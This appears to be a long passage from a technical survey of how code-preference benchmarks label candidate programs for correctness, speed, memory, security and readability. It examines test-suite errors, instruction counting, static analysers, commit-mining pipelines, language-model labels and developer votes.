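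The labels are right only if the tests match the instruction. A false pass is a wrong solution that no test catches. A false fail is a correct solution that fails because a test requires something the instruction doesn't mention, or because the test itself is wrong. Both can happen to the prime-testing functions from the opening example. Suppose this is the whole suite, and each test has a limit of two seconds:

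```python
assert is_prime(2) == True
assert is_prime(9) == False
assert is_prime(1000000007) == True
```

Candidate B wrongly treats 0 and 1 as prime, but it passes because neither number is in the test suite. Candidate A is correct for every input, but it needs about a billion divisions for the last test and runs out of time. The instruction sets no time limit, so this is a false fail. The benchmark would record B as more correct, although only B has a bug.

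### What the errors do to a pair

A label is reversed only if both errors occur. If B's false pass is the only error, A is wrong too, so both programs are wrong. If A's false fail is the only error, B is correct too, so both programs are correct. In either case, neither program is better on correctness.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the candidates that pass are wrong, that 3 per cent of those that fail are correct, and that the two errors are independent:

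| Candidate that passed | Candidate that failed | Share of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 92.15% | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.85% | No better member |
| Correct | Correct | 2.85% | No better member |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.15% | Reversed |

About 7.9 per cent of the pairs are invalid, but only 0.15 per cent are reversed.

Assuming independence probably understates the number of reversed pairs, because a careless test suite is likely to produce both false passes and false fails. Suppose the average rates stay the same but all the errors fall in a tenth of the tasks. In those tasks, 50 per cent of passes and 30 per cent of fails are false, so 15 per cent of the pairs are reversed. Reversed pairs then make up 1.5 per cent of the whole benchmark, ten times as many as before, although the share of invalid pairs falls slightly, to 6.5 per cent.

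### EvalPlus

HumanEval originally had an average of 9.6 tests per exercise. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, suspected that this was too few and built EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests automatically. (Jiawei Liu later led the work on CodePrefBench.) It works as follows:

1. ChatGPT gets the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs meant to cover difficult cases.
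2. EvalPlus alters these inputs according to their type, for example by adding 1 to an integer or repeating an item in a list, to make up to 1,000 more.
3. It discards inputs that break the exercise's preconditions, such as n > 0. Liu, Xia and colleagues wrote preconditions by hand for 83 of the 164 exercises.
4. It runs the candidate and the reference solution on each remaining input, and fails the candidate if their outputs differ.

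The result, HumanEval+, has an average of 764.1 tests per exercise. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4 to 76.2 per cent, so about 20 of the 145 solutions that had passed were wrong. Nearly all of the 26 models scored lower, and two open models that had seemed no better than ChatGPT overtook it.

One HumanEval exercise is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. HumanEval's inputs happened not to reveal this error, but an added test in which both lists are `[6, 8, 1]` did.

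Which tests are used matters more than how many. Liu, Xia and colleagues also made a version with an average of only 16.1 tests per exercise, chosen partly because they caught other models' wrong solutions. GPT-4 scored 78.0 per cent on it, close to its score on the full set.

EvalPlus compares every candidate with the reference solution, so an error in the reference produces wrong labels. Liu, Xia and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's references. One, a function that checks dates, lacked a pair of brackets and so rejected 31 December 1999. Comparison with that reference would fail a correct candidate on this date and pass a candidate with the same mistake. The researchers rewrote and tested all the references.

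MBPP needed similar repairs. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, EvalPlus's developers kept 399 exercises, corrected wrong solutions and raised the average number of tests from 3.1 to 108.5. They later dropped another 21 because some of MBPP's own tests were wrong. They told users to expect scores about four points higher because of this and other corrections.

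In CodePrefBench's correctness set, the good candidate is the reference solution, so it passes by construction. False passes should be rare if the rewritten references are right. False fails are the bigger concern. Liu, Xia and colleagues warn that exercise descriptions are often too vague, for example about which inputs are allowed or how to handle an exception. A model's solution with different but reasonable behaviour would end up as the bad candidate.

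### Audits of contest suites

Contest problems specify their inputs and outputs much more precisely, but their test suites have errors too. The best-documented case is CodeContests, released with *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022). Its builders cut their estimated rate of false passes from 62 to 4 per cent by adding tests and filtering out problems. They made the new tests by altering existing inputs, and some of the altered inputs broke the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description requires a positive number. A correct program may do anything with such an input. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that in 35 of 122 problems, at least one solution that CodeContests lists as correct failed the tests. Sometimes the cause was an invalid input, and sometimes the problem allowed several right answers but the test accepted only one.

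So the same additions that reduced false passes also created false fails. Even rare errors add up over a long suite. If each of 764 tests had a one in 10,000 chance of rejecting a given correct solution, independently of the others, about 7 per cent of correct solutions would fail. *CodeContests-O* (2026) measures both error rates on solutions already known to be right or wrong. The original CodeContests suites pass 18.5 per cent of the wrong solutions. The improved *CodeContests-O* suites pass 9.1 per cent of them but reject 10.6 per cent of the correct ones. The largest version of *CodeContests+* (2025), which simply generated more tests, did worse on both counts.

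*AutoCode* (2025) reports much lower error rates. Its generated suites pass 1.3 per cent of the solutions that the contest's official tests reject, and reject 1.2 per cent of those that the official tests accept. But the official tests can also be wrong. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a program that received full marks on a USA Computing Olympiad problem whose input is a list of cows and their strategies. If n cows share a strategy, the program's final loop takes n² steps. An LLM judge detected this and wrote a test in which all 200,000 cows share one strategy, so the loop takes 40 billion steps.

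Even error rates as low as *AutoCode*'s can mislabel many pairs. They are shares of all wrong and all correct solutions, whereas the labels in a pair depend on what share of the passing candidates are wrong and what share of the failing ones are correct. Those shares depend on how often the source model succeeds. If it solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, 1.17 per cent of all attempts are wrong but pass and 9.88 per cent are correct and pass, so 10.6 per cent of the passing solutions are wrong. If it succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts, hardly any of the passing solutions are wrong, but 9.9 per cent of the failing ones are correct. None of these papers calculates these shares, but they matter for anyone who takes candidates from strong models to get subtle bugs, as Jiang and colleagues did for CodeJudgeBench. When a strong model fails an easy problem, the test may well be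 wrong. How often this happens in CodeJudgeBench is unclear, since its labels come from LiveCodeBench's test suites and the figures above are for other collections.

### Audits of SWE-bench

The tests in SWE-bench have more serious problems, mainly because maintainers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. Early studies cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* found that 7.8 and 12.75 per cent of the patches they examined passed the tests but were wrong. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for code that the existing ones never ran, then generated plausible wrong patches and wrote tests to catch those. The stronger suites rejected 19.8 per cent of patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified (2,184 of 11,041), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent.

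Some of those rejections could be false fails. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found that the new tests for 53 of them depended on details of the reference patch. They revised or removed these tests, but may have missed others.

Writing the right tests in advance is also hard. *TestJack* (2026) compares tests written from the task alone with an audit of each passing submission. The tests written in advance caught only 13.4 per cent of the submissions that the audit rejected. A builder with a few thousand pairs could therefore get better labels by looking for faults in each good candidate individually.

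OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines false fails in the benchmark. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch fails if it has no function of that name. In another, the tests check three bugs that the maintainers had fixed at once, but the issue describes only one of them. The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the figure for the whole benchmark would be 16 per cent.

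*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered all 500 tasks. Two LLM judges read each issue and its tests, and a task counted as overspecified if both thought the tests would reject some reasonable correct fix. They flagged 23 per cent of the tasks. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for these tasks and reran 2,186 leading agents' patches that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61 per cent now passed. Looser tests also let some wrong patches through, so as a control they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. There, 29 per cent of the failed patches passed. The flags clearly identify tests that reject correct patches, but the 61 per cent probably includes some wrong patches.

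On the 413 tasks where the two judges agreed, the leading agents produced 3,246 failing patches, and 2,434 of them (75 per cent) were on the 117 flagged tasks. Of all the failing patches, 1,331 (41 per cent) passed the looser tests. If preference pairs are built from leading agents' patches, up to two-fifths of the "bad" candidates could therefore be correct.

SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder collection, is no more reliable. OpenAI estimated in its July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdrew an earlier recommendation to use it.

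### The SWE-Gym audit

The most detailed audit covers SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two families of language models to compare every assertion (a single check within a test) with the issue. When either family flagged an assertion, coding agents wrote patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on them. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected a patch that the models considered a reasonable reading of the issue. Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55 per cent) were flawed by this measure.

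The verdicts depend partly on models' judgement of what was reasonable. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of the assertions, both agreed that neither the issue nor the project's code settled the detail.

The 55 per cent is a share of tasks, so it can't replace the 3 per cent in the worked example. A flawed task rejects some correct fixes but may accept many others. Zhang and colleagues come closer to the right quantity in a smaller experiment. They disabled the flagged assertions in 20 flawed tasks that their model sometimes solved, and 30 per cent of the previously failed attempts passed.

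They also measured false passes on tasks that had survived the audit. Of 1,854 different passing patches, 26.1 per cent were wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if both model families rejected it and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before, so the true share may be higher.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many preference pairs are mislabelled, though Zhang and colleagues do not make one. Building these pairs requires tasks that the source model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In a sample of 512 tasks, 20 per cent of those it sometimes solved were flawed, compared with 74 per cent of those it never solved. If 30 per cent of the failures in flawed tasks are false, the overall rate of false fails is about 6 per cent. With a false-pass rate of 26 per cent, and assuming the two kinds of error are independent, about 30 per cent of the pairs would be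 invalid and 1.6 per cent reversed. The estimate relies on 20 tasks and one small model, but it suggests that the rates in the worked example are far too optimistic for code from real projects.

In one SWE-Gym task, the issue asks for a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function in the data library pandas. It does not say what the warning should be, but the tests require the exact sentence the maintainers wrote. In one group of eight attempts, all added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the maintainers' sentence, and four others failed only because of their wording. A pair with one passing and one failing patch could therefore consist of two correct patches, and a judge that remembered the pandas source code would have an advantage in picking the one that passed.

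The builder of a preference benchmark can easily repair this kind of flaw by adding the missing requirement to the instruction. The label is then correct, even though neither candidate's author saw the requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repairs agents' tasks similarly, accepting a revised instruction only if someone who hasn't seen the original solution can use it to write code that passes the hidden tests.

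### Nearly correct programs

A candidate that passes 99 out of 100 tests counts as bad under the all-tests rule, just like one that passes none. Some programming contests give points for each test, while others accept only a perfect program. A benchmark builder could instead call a candidate good if its pass rate exceeds a threshold. Earlier work on AceCodeRM, one of the reward models tested on CodeJudgeBench, used a threshold of 80 per cent and required a minimum gap between the two candidates' pass rates.

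*CodeScaler* uses the stricter rule for its training pairs, arguing that a program with a high pass rate may have further errors that the tests don't cover, so calling it good makes the labels less reliable. To test this, the researchers trained a second reward model on pairs in which any program with a pass rate above 70 per cent counted as good. They then used each reward model to train a code model. The code model trained with the strict version scored an average of 38.56 over four benchmarks, against 37.94 with the looser one. When the reward models were used instead to pick the best of eight samples, the averages were 42.88 for the strict version and 42.41 for the looser one.

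These differences are small. In the training experiment, the strict rule's lead came almost entirely from MBPP, where it was ahead by 4.8 points. The looser rule did better on CodeContests and Codeforces. Partial credit may be more useful on hard problems, where few attempts are perfect.

A better reason for a benchmark to be strict is that a pass rate depends on the mixture of tests. If the suite for the prime-testing exercise uses the numbers 1 to 100, candidate B fails only on 1 and has a pass rate of 99 per cent. If it uses 0 to 9, the same program fails twice and has a pass rate of 80 per cent, which is not above the AceCodeRM threshold. A threshold would also label some of the near misses in MBPPPlusFix-Hard as good, although the purpose of that set is to test whether they can be told from correct programs.

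Under the strict rule, a single faulty test is enough to fail a correct program, whereas a threshold would allow for one failure, so the test suite must be carefully checked. When *CodeAssay* (2026) regraded 1,890 programs after an audit of its tasks, 83 changed from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

### Code that tests cannot label

Some code is too hard to run. Liu and colleagues point out that a program may need particular hardware or exact software versions, and that a fragment may not run without the code around it. For *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected source files from public projects and kept only those that could run without other files from the same project, about 5 per cent of the total.

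Erfanian and colleagues' benchmark has pairs of code completions, one of which contains an invented name, such as a method that doesn't exist. The good completion must run without errors, and the bad one must produce a specific error. This check needs no tests, but it only shows whether code crashes. They therefore exclude logical mistakes, where the program runs but gives the wrong answer.

Other programs are easy to run but have no single correct output to compare against. If a problem asks for any shortest route, several routes may be equally short, and the builder needs a separate program, called a checker or special judge, to verify the answer. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) leaves such problems out. Automatic test generation also needs a trustworthy reference solution. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) began with 47,100 contest problems and kept 32,500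 after removing those that lacked a reference program or did not use standard input and output. For 6.6 per cent of the remaining problems, every reference program was wrong.

Correctness tests can't settle matters of taste or distinguish between two programs that both work, even if one is faster, safer or easier to read.

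## Labelling speed, memory use, security and readability

When both candidates pass every test, a benchmark builder has to choose another quality to compare and a way to measure it. Processor counters can measure speed, and static analysers can detect security flaws. Readability has no comparable tool, so its labels come from the opinions of developers and language models. In practice, most labels for memory use do too. Labels based on a tool's output reflect only what the tool detects, which is often narrower than "faster" or "more secure".

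### Counting instructions

Timing both candidates on the existing tests is an unreliable way to label speed, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*. Most tests use small inputs, and when a program finishes almost at once, other activity on the computer can badly distort the timing. Small inputs also hide the difference between efficient and inefficient methods. A recursive Fibonacci function, which repeatedly computes the same values, can be as fast as a simple loop for the first few numbers.

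The size of the input can reverse a speed label. Suppose one program executes 5,000 + 10n instructions for an input of size n, and another executes n². The second is faster up to n = 75 and slower from n = 76.

Large inputs don't always require much computation. Half of all whole numbers are even, and the two prime-testing functions from the opening example stop after one division on a large even number. For any composite number, both functions stop at the smallest divisor above 1, so they make the same number of divisions. Candidate B also computes a square root, so candidate A would probably be slightly faster on a suite of large even numbers. Candidate B is noticeably faster only on large primes.

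Liu, Xie and colleagues had a language model write a generator of demanding inputs for each exercise, because such inputs can be far too long for the model to write out directly. For a primality test, the generator looks for the largest prime below a given limit. The researchers doubled the limit until a correct solution ran for 20 seconds or used 16 gigabytes of memory.

They then counted the machine instructions that each solution executed, using a counter built into the processor. The count hardly varies between runs, unlike the running time. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) uses the same measure for the same reason, but still averages five runs. However, some instructions take longer than others, and a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory or a network will look faster than it is. This probably matters little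 for short Python exercises.

The resulting benchmark, EvalPerf, ranks correct solutions to 121 exercises. To build it, Liu, Xie and colleagues took 50 solutions from each of 21 models for the exercises in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, kept the correct ones and sorted them from slow to fast. They started a new group wherever the instruction count fell by more than

20% + √(10,000 / t)

where t is the count of the slower solution. At a million instructions the drop has to exceed 30 per cent, and at 100 million it has to exceed 21 per cent. They kept an exercise only if it had at least four groups and every solution needed more than 10,000 instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world". The slowest solution in each group became a reference solution.

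CodePrefBench's 352 speed pairs come from these references, which Liu and colleagues sampled "at a step size of 3", presumably pairing the slowest reference with the fourth slowest, the second slowest with the fifth, and so on. Each step cuts the instruction count by more than 20 per cent, so the faster candidate needs less than 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, of the slower one's instructions. This wide margin makes measurement noise unlikely to reverse a label, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether a judge would detect an improvement of 10 or 20 per cent.

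### An early return against a full scan

A wide margin on one input does not guarantee the same winner on another. Suppose the instruction asks for a function that checks whether a list contains any value twice:

```python
# Candidate A
def has_duplicate(items):
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)

# Candidate B
def has_duplicate(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
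            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Candidate A puts every item in the list into a set, which keeps only one copy of each value. Candidate B compares the items two at a time and stops at the first match. If the list has 10,000 different items, A makes 10,000 insertions and B makes 49,995,000 comparisons, so the label is A. If the first two items are equal, A still makes 10,000 insertions but B makes only one comparison, so the label is B. A generator that filled the list with random numbers from 1 to 100 would also favour B, because the first number would usually appear again within about a hundred places.

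CodePrefBench has a similar pair. One candidate returns as soon as it finds a duplicate, but it copies the rest of the list at every step. DeepSeek V2.5 chose the other candidate, citing the copying but not accounting for the early return, and the benchmark counts this choice as wrong. Liu and colleagues explain that the early return can outweigh the copying when a duplicate occurs near the start of the list. The prompt omits the input that decided the label, so the judge cannot determine whether the early return outweighs the copying. A benchmark could fix this by describing the input in the instruction.

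The labels also depend on how Python runs code. In another pair, one candidate counts occurrences with Python's built-in `str.count` and the other uses a handwritten loop. Both take time proportional to the length of the text, so a judge that compares only the algorithms would call the pair a tie. But the built-in function is much faster because the standard version of Python runs it as optimised C code.

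### What a security analyser can establish

CodePrefBench's security pairs come from CyberSecEval, a benchmark that Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) describe in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*. Its analyser, the Insecure Code Detector, has 189 rules for 50 kinds of weakness in eight languages. For example, the rules flag calls to the C function `strcpy`, which copies text without checking that it fits in the space available. They flag risky practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, so a flagged line may be harmless in its context.

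Liu and colleagues turned flagged code into pairs as follows:

1. They took the 351 Python samples in CyberSecEval that the analyser had flagged.
2. They asked GPT-4o to repair each one.
3. They ran the analyser again to confirm that the weakness was gone.
4. They had GPT-4o write a new instruction that favoured neither version.

This gave 207 pairs. The instructions had to be reworded because a language model had written CyberSecEval's originals from the insecure code. One instruction asked for a SHA1 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint no longer considered safe. The repaired code used the safer SHA-256, so it did not do what the instruction asked. With the original wording, DeepSeek V2.5 preferred the insecure version because it matched the request.

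The label shows that the analyser found a pattern in one candidate and not in the other. It does not show that the repaired code still works, since the procedure has no test for that. Another pair in CodePrefBench compares two ways of running the system command `ps`, which lists running programs. Here is a simplified version, with a fault added to the repair:

```python
# Flagged
output = os.popen("ps -p " + pid).read()

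# Repaired
output = subprocess.run(["ps", "-p", pid]).stdout
```

The first version passes its text to the system's command shell. If an attacker can set `pid` to `1; rm -rf *`, the shell will run `ps` and then delete files. The second version passes the same text to `ps` as a plain argument, so nothing is deleted. But it doesn't capture the output, so `output` is always `None`. An analyser would flag the first version and accept the second, and the benchmark would label the second as better. Because the judge is prompted to choose the program that better meets the criterion "while following" the instruction, it could reasonably prefer the first.

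The label also does not show that the repaired code is safe. Bhatt and colleagues checked their detector by labelling 50 completions per language by hand. Of the completions it flagged, 96 per cent were insecure, and it flagged 79 per cent of the insecure ones. In their tests of seven models, it flagged about 30 per cent of all completions. At these rates, it would flag 30 of every 100 completions, about 29 of them insecure, and miss about eight insecure ones among the other 70. Roughly 11 per cent of the code that passes the detector would therefore be insecure.

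Even that may be optimistic, because Bhatt and colleagues built their prompts from open-source code that the detector had already flagged, so the completions probably contain mostly the weaknesses it has rules for. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares analysers' flags with the separate security checks of several benchmarks and gets much worse results. On one of them, SecEvalPlus, 80.0 to 83.3 per cent of the flagged programs by two Qwen models were insecure, compared with 81.1 to 87.3 per cent of all their programs, so a flagged program was no more likely to be insecure than one picked at random. On RiskyPy, whose tasks were chosen because analysers flag their solutions, the analysers still missed between 6 and 20 per cent of the insecure programs.

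Checking by hand can miss weaknesses too. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), reviewers labelled 1,080 generated programs to compare their labels with the reports of two analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL. They checked each program only for the weakness its task was meant to provoke, so a program they labelled secure could have a different one.

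For a preference label, the repaired candidate doesn't have to be safe, only safer than the original, and removing a real weakness will usually make it so. The label is wrong if the flagged pattern was harmless or if the repair introduced something worse. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o edited the better candidate in every pair, so signs of its editing could reveal the right answer. Several judges from 2024 got more than 97 per cent of these pairs right, and they could have done so by recognising either the weakness or the repair.

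### Turning project history into pairs

Analysers need a list of patterns and speed measurements need code that runs. Most code in real projects can't run on its own, and no list of patterns covers readability. Paul and colleagues therefore built much of Themis-CodeRewardBench from commits, which are recorded changes to a project's files. Each commit has an old version, a new version and a message in which the developer describes the change. Their pipeline works like this:

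1. A database query finds commits on GitHub that change a single file in an openly licensed project. It drops those with empty messages such as "wip" or "yolo".
2. Language models propose search terms for each criterion, such as "memoize" for speed, "memory leak" for memory use, "dead code" for readability and "sql injection" for security.
3. The commits that match these terms serve as examples for training a small classifier for each criterion, which then finds more commits of the same kind.
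4. A filter keeps commits that maintainers merged after a pull request (a proposed change that others can review) and that nobody reverted. The project must have at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
5. Several language models read both versions and the message, and rate from 1 to 5 how much the change improves the criterion and whether it does anything else. Only changes with a clear, single purpose on which the models agree remain.
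6. A language model writes an instruction that could have led a developer to either version "with equal likelihood".

The new version becomes the better candidate. The classifiers are useful because search terms alone are crude. For example, the speed list includes "hash", and the readability list includes "solid", which names a set of design principles but is also an ordinary word.

Paul and colleagues combined these pairs with pairs from existing datasets to reach the total of about 8,900. The totals below come from adding up their counts for each dataset:

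| Criterion | Pairs | Share from the commit pipeline | Language with fewest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | About 4,780 | 17% | C#, 42 |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 91% | C, 13 |
| Speed | 1,309 | 18% | C, 4 |
| Security | 991 | 78% | C#, 37 |
| Memory use | 289 | 87% | C#, 8 |

Correctness makes up more than half of the benchmark and memory use about 3 per cent, so the overall average is mainly a correctness score. The languages are just as uneven, with 2,566 pairs in Python and 188 in C#. Some combinations of language and criterion have too few pairs to use. C has only four speed pairs, for example, so a judge that guesses at random has a one in 16 chance of getting them all right.

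The same criterion can also mean different things in different languages. The 1,071 speed pairs from datasets that ran the programs are all in C++ or Python. The 176 speed pairs in the other six languages come from commits, and their labels are based on developers' intentions and models' judgements of the result. If a judge does better on speed in C++ than in Java, the reason could be the language, the kind of code (contest programs or project files), or whether speed was measured.

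A computer can record how much memory a program uses, so memory labels could come from measurement. Paul and colleagues use such records in the training data for their own reward models, taking pairs of contest programs in which the better solution is at least five times as efficient. In the benchmark, however, 252 of the 289 memory pairs come from the commit pipeline, and the other 37 are commits that people checked.

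### Is later code better?

A label from the pipeline is correct only if the new version is better than the old one. Liu and colleagues, who trained their CodeFavor models partly on commits, give the usual reason for assuming this in a footnote: software develops towards improvement, so later code is often better. Some noise does little harm in training data, but a benchmark needs the later code to be better in nearly every pair.

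Their own filtering gives a first impression of how often it is. They had Llama-3-70B review 22,469 Python commits, and it discarded 8.1 per cent because the change was not clearly an improvement. This doesn't mean that the other 91.9 per cent were improvements, because the model knew which version was newer and had read the developer's message. One of the discarded commits was supposed to let a program continue when an optional package is missing:

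```python
try:
    from .cm import RmdFileContentsManager
except ImportError as e:
    RmdFileContentsManager = e.message
```

The model predicted that the program would now keep running, but rejected the commit as too minor. Rejecting it was correct, but the model's explanation omitted the best reason. Exceptions in Python 3 have no `message` attribute, so the new code crashes in exactly the situation it was written for.

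The Themis pipeline has more safeguards. It uses merged changes, which have usually had some human attention, and drops reverted ones, which removes some of the obvious failures. But maintainers can merge a change for reasons unrelated to the criterion, and they often correct a bad change with another commit instead of reverting it. A developer may also write "faster" in a commit message without having measured the speed.

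The models in step 5 do not make an independent comparison either. Their prompt marks the old and new versions, includes the message, and presents the change as the work of a colleague whose job is to improve the code. It does warn them that the message may be inaccurate and tells them to check it against the code. But they can only approve or reject the new version, and a rejection removes the pair instead of reversing its label, even if they think the old version was better. A direct test of the premise would be to show models or developers the two versions in random order, without the message, and count how often they prefer the older one.

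Some labels may be right but impossible for a judge to work out. For example, "unused function" is one of the search terms for readability. Deleting a function makes a file tidier, but it breaks the program if other code calls that function. The developer could search the whole project for calls, but the judge sees only one file and an instruction that a model wrote afterwards.

### Labels from language models

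In the Themis pipeline, models only filter labels that come from the order of the commits. A cheaper option is to have a model provide the labels. For *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) collected 10,000 instructions, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 14 models. GPT-3.5 scored every response from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities: following instructions, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to an instruction form a preference pair, and the team trained a model on these pairs.

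Here the scoring prompt defines each quality. The readability prompt is largely about comments and documentation. GPT-3.5 described one response's code as clear but scored it 2 out of 5 because the comments were "minimal". A reward model trained on these readability scores would learn to favour comments, which CodePrefBench strips from most of its pairs.

To check the model's scores, two of Weyssow and colleagues rated 100 responses, 20 for each quality, on a scale from 1 to 10. They counted ratings within two points of each other as agreeing, and they report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. For readability, GPT-3.5's agreement was 0.83 with one rater and 0.91 with the other, while the two raters' agreement with each other was only 0.64. GPT-4, the stronger model, had lower agreement with the raters, at 0.48 and 0.43. They conclude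 that GPT-3.5 may be a reliable stand-in for human judgement.

The check is too small and too lenient to support much confidence. With 20 responses per quality, a single rating can change the raw agreement by five percentage points. The two-point tolerance is generous because two people choosing ratings from 1 to 10 at random would agree 44 per cent of the time. If they used only ratings from 7 to 10, they would agree 88 per cent of the time, and the human raters tended to give high ratings. Kappa is supposed to correct for chance agreement, but it becomes unstable when nearly all the ratings count as agreeing.

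The check also did not test the labels themselves. The labels depend on telling four different models' responses apart, which the raters never did because all 100 responses came from one small model that Weyssow and colleagues had trained on GPT-3.5's own scores. In a separate experiment with HumanEval+ exercises, GPT-3.5 gave similar ratings to programs that passed the tests and programs that failed them, while GPT-4 clearly preferred the ones that passed.

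Newer models also produce poor labels when they work alone. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's judgements of whether individual functions were correct with the results of unit tests. The model agreed with the tests on 94.1 per cent of the failing functions but only 52.2 per cent of the passing ones. Overall agreement was 73.2 per cent. These figures imply that about half the functions failed the tests, and that about a third of those the model called faulty had passed. A code model trained on GPT-5.4 mini's labels did worse than one trained on the test results.

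Such a bias damages pairs less than single labels. Suppose one function in a pair passes and the other fails, and the model's errors on the two are independent. The model then gives the correct preference with probability 0.522 × 0.941, or 49 per cent, and the reverse preference with probability 0.478 × 0.059, or 3 per cent. In the remaining 48 per cent of cases, it gives both functions the same verdict. A builder who dropped those ties would lose nearly half the pairs, but about 95 per cent of the remaining labels would be right. This is a good reason to use models as strict filters, as Paul and colleagues do.

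### Testing models on pairs that models chose

A strict filter causes a different problem, because it changes which pairs are in the benchmark. Suppose that 70 per cent of real improvements are obvious and 30 per cent are subtle, and that the filter models accept all the obvious ones but only a third of the subtle ones. A judge that gets all the obvious pairs right and guesses on the subtle ones would score 85 per cent on the full set but 94 per cent on the filtered set, because the filter removes most of the subtle pairs. CodeJudgeBench's hard split has the opposite effect, since it collects pairs that models got wrong.

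The effect is largest when the judge resembles the filter models. Paul and colleagues tested reward models. These are smaller than the frontier models that did the filtering, and they see neither the commit message nor the other version of the code. Most of them did badly on everything except correctness, so the filter did not make the pairs easy for them. It is a bigger concern when the benchmark is used to compare large general-purpose models.

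The Themis-RM reward models, which Paul and colleagues trained themselves, have a different advantage because their training data include 126,586 commit pairs from the same pipeline. The training and benchmark data are separated by project and date, and a filter also removes any training example whose instruction shares a run of 13 words or word fragments with one in the benchmark. These precautions should prevent the models from memorising the answers, but the models could still learn what the pipeline tends to select, such as the kinds of change that its classifiers label as tidying up.

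One of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation for the models' high scores. They trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model only on readability pairs, and it got 71 per cent of the benchmark's readability pairs right. Skywork-Reward-V2, another group's reward model of the same size, got 75 per cent without training on the pipeline's pairs. The full Themis model got 86 per cent, but it had also trained on the pipeline's pairs for the other four criteria, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it judges code better or is just more familiar with the pipeline. Testing the models on readability pairs from a different source, labelled by developers who did not know which version was newer, could separate the two explanations.

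## Labelling by developers' votes

A developer can vote on pairs that no tool can label, because a vote needs neither tests nor a measurable criterion. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EDIT-Bench*, collected code-editing requests that people made at work and selected about 470 that were interesting and hard enough for a benchmark. They managed to write tests for only 109 of these requests, but users had already chosen between two edits for all of them.

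How useful a vote is depends on how the builder collects it. The builder has to decide who votes, whether they vote on their own task or someone else's, what they can do with the code first, how many people vote on each pair, and what happens when they are undecided or disagree. CodePrefBench collects votes from a panel, while BigCodeArena collects them from the person who wrote the request. EDIT-Bench and its predecessor, described in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), collect votes inside a code editor.

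| Collection | Voter | Task | What the voter can do first | Votes per pair | If undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodePrefBench, developer set | One of 18 panel members | Benchmark exercise | Read the code and perhaps test it by hand | Three | Skip the pair |
| BigCodeArena | Visitor to the site | The voter's own | Run, use and edit both programs | One | Vote "tie" or "both bad" |
| Copilot Arena | User of an editor extension | The voter's own | Read both completions | One | Keep typing |
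| EDIT-Bench | User of an editor extension | The voter's own | Read both edits | One | Accept neither |

A benchmark can be described in terms of "human preference" even if nobody voted on the answers. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang et al., 2024) presents CodeArena, a benchmark for which four employees wrote questions based on real ones. Four senior developers then voted on whether each question was valid and solvable, and 397 questions got the approval of at least three. GPT-4o compares the answers, and its preferences determine the scores.

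### The CodePrefBench panel

Liu and colleagues gave each pair in the developer set to three of their 18 developers and asked which answer they would use for the instruction. Developers could skip a pair if the answers were equally good. The question came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. About two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95 per cent had programmed for more than two years. In Python, 43 per cent rated themselves advanced and the rest intermediate.

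Developers asked "Which would you use?" must each decide how much correctness, brevity and readability count. The question is also hypothetical here, because the code was for benchmark exercises and the developers would never have to use or maintain it.

A developer took 7.8 minutes per task on average, and one task in a hundred took 26 minutes or more. Liu and colleagues price the time of all three developers at 6.1 dollars per task, using California's minimum wage. At 60 dollars an hour, it would cost 23.40 dollars.

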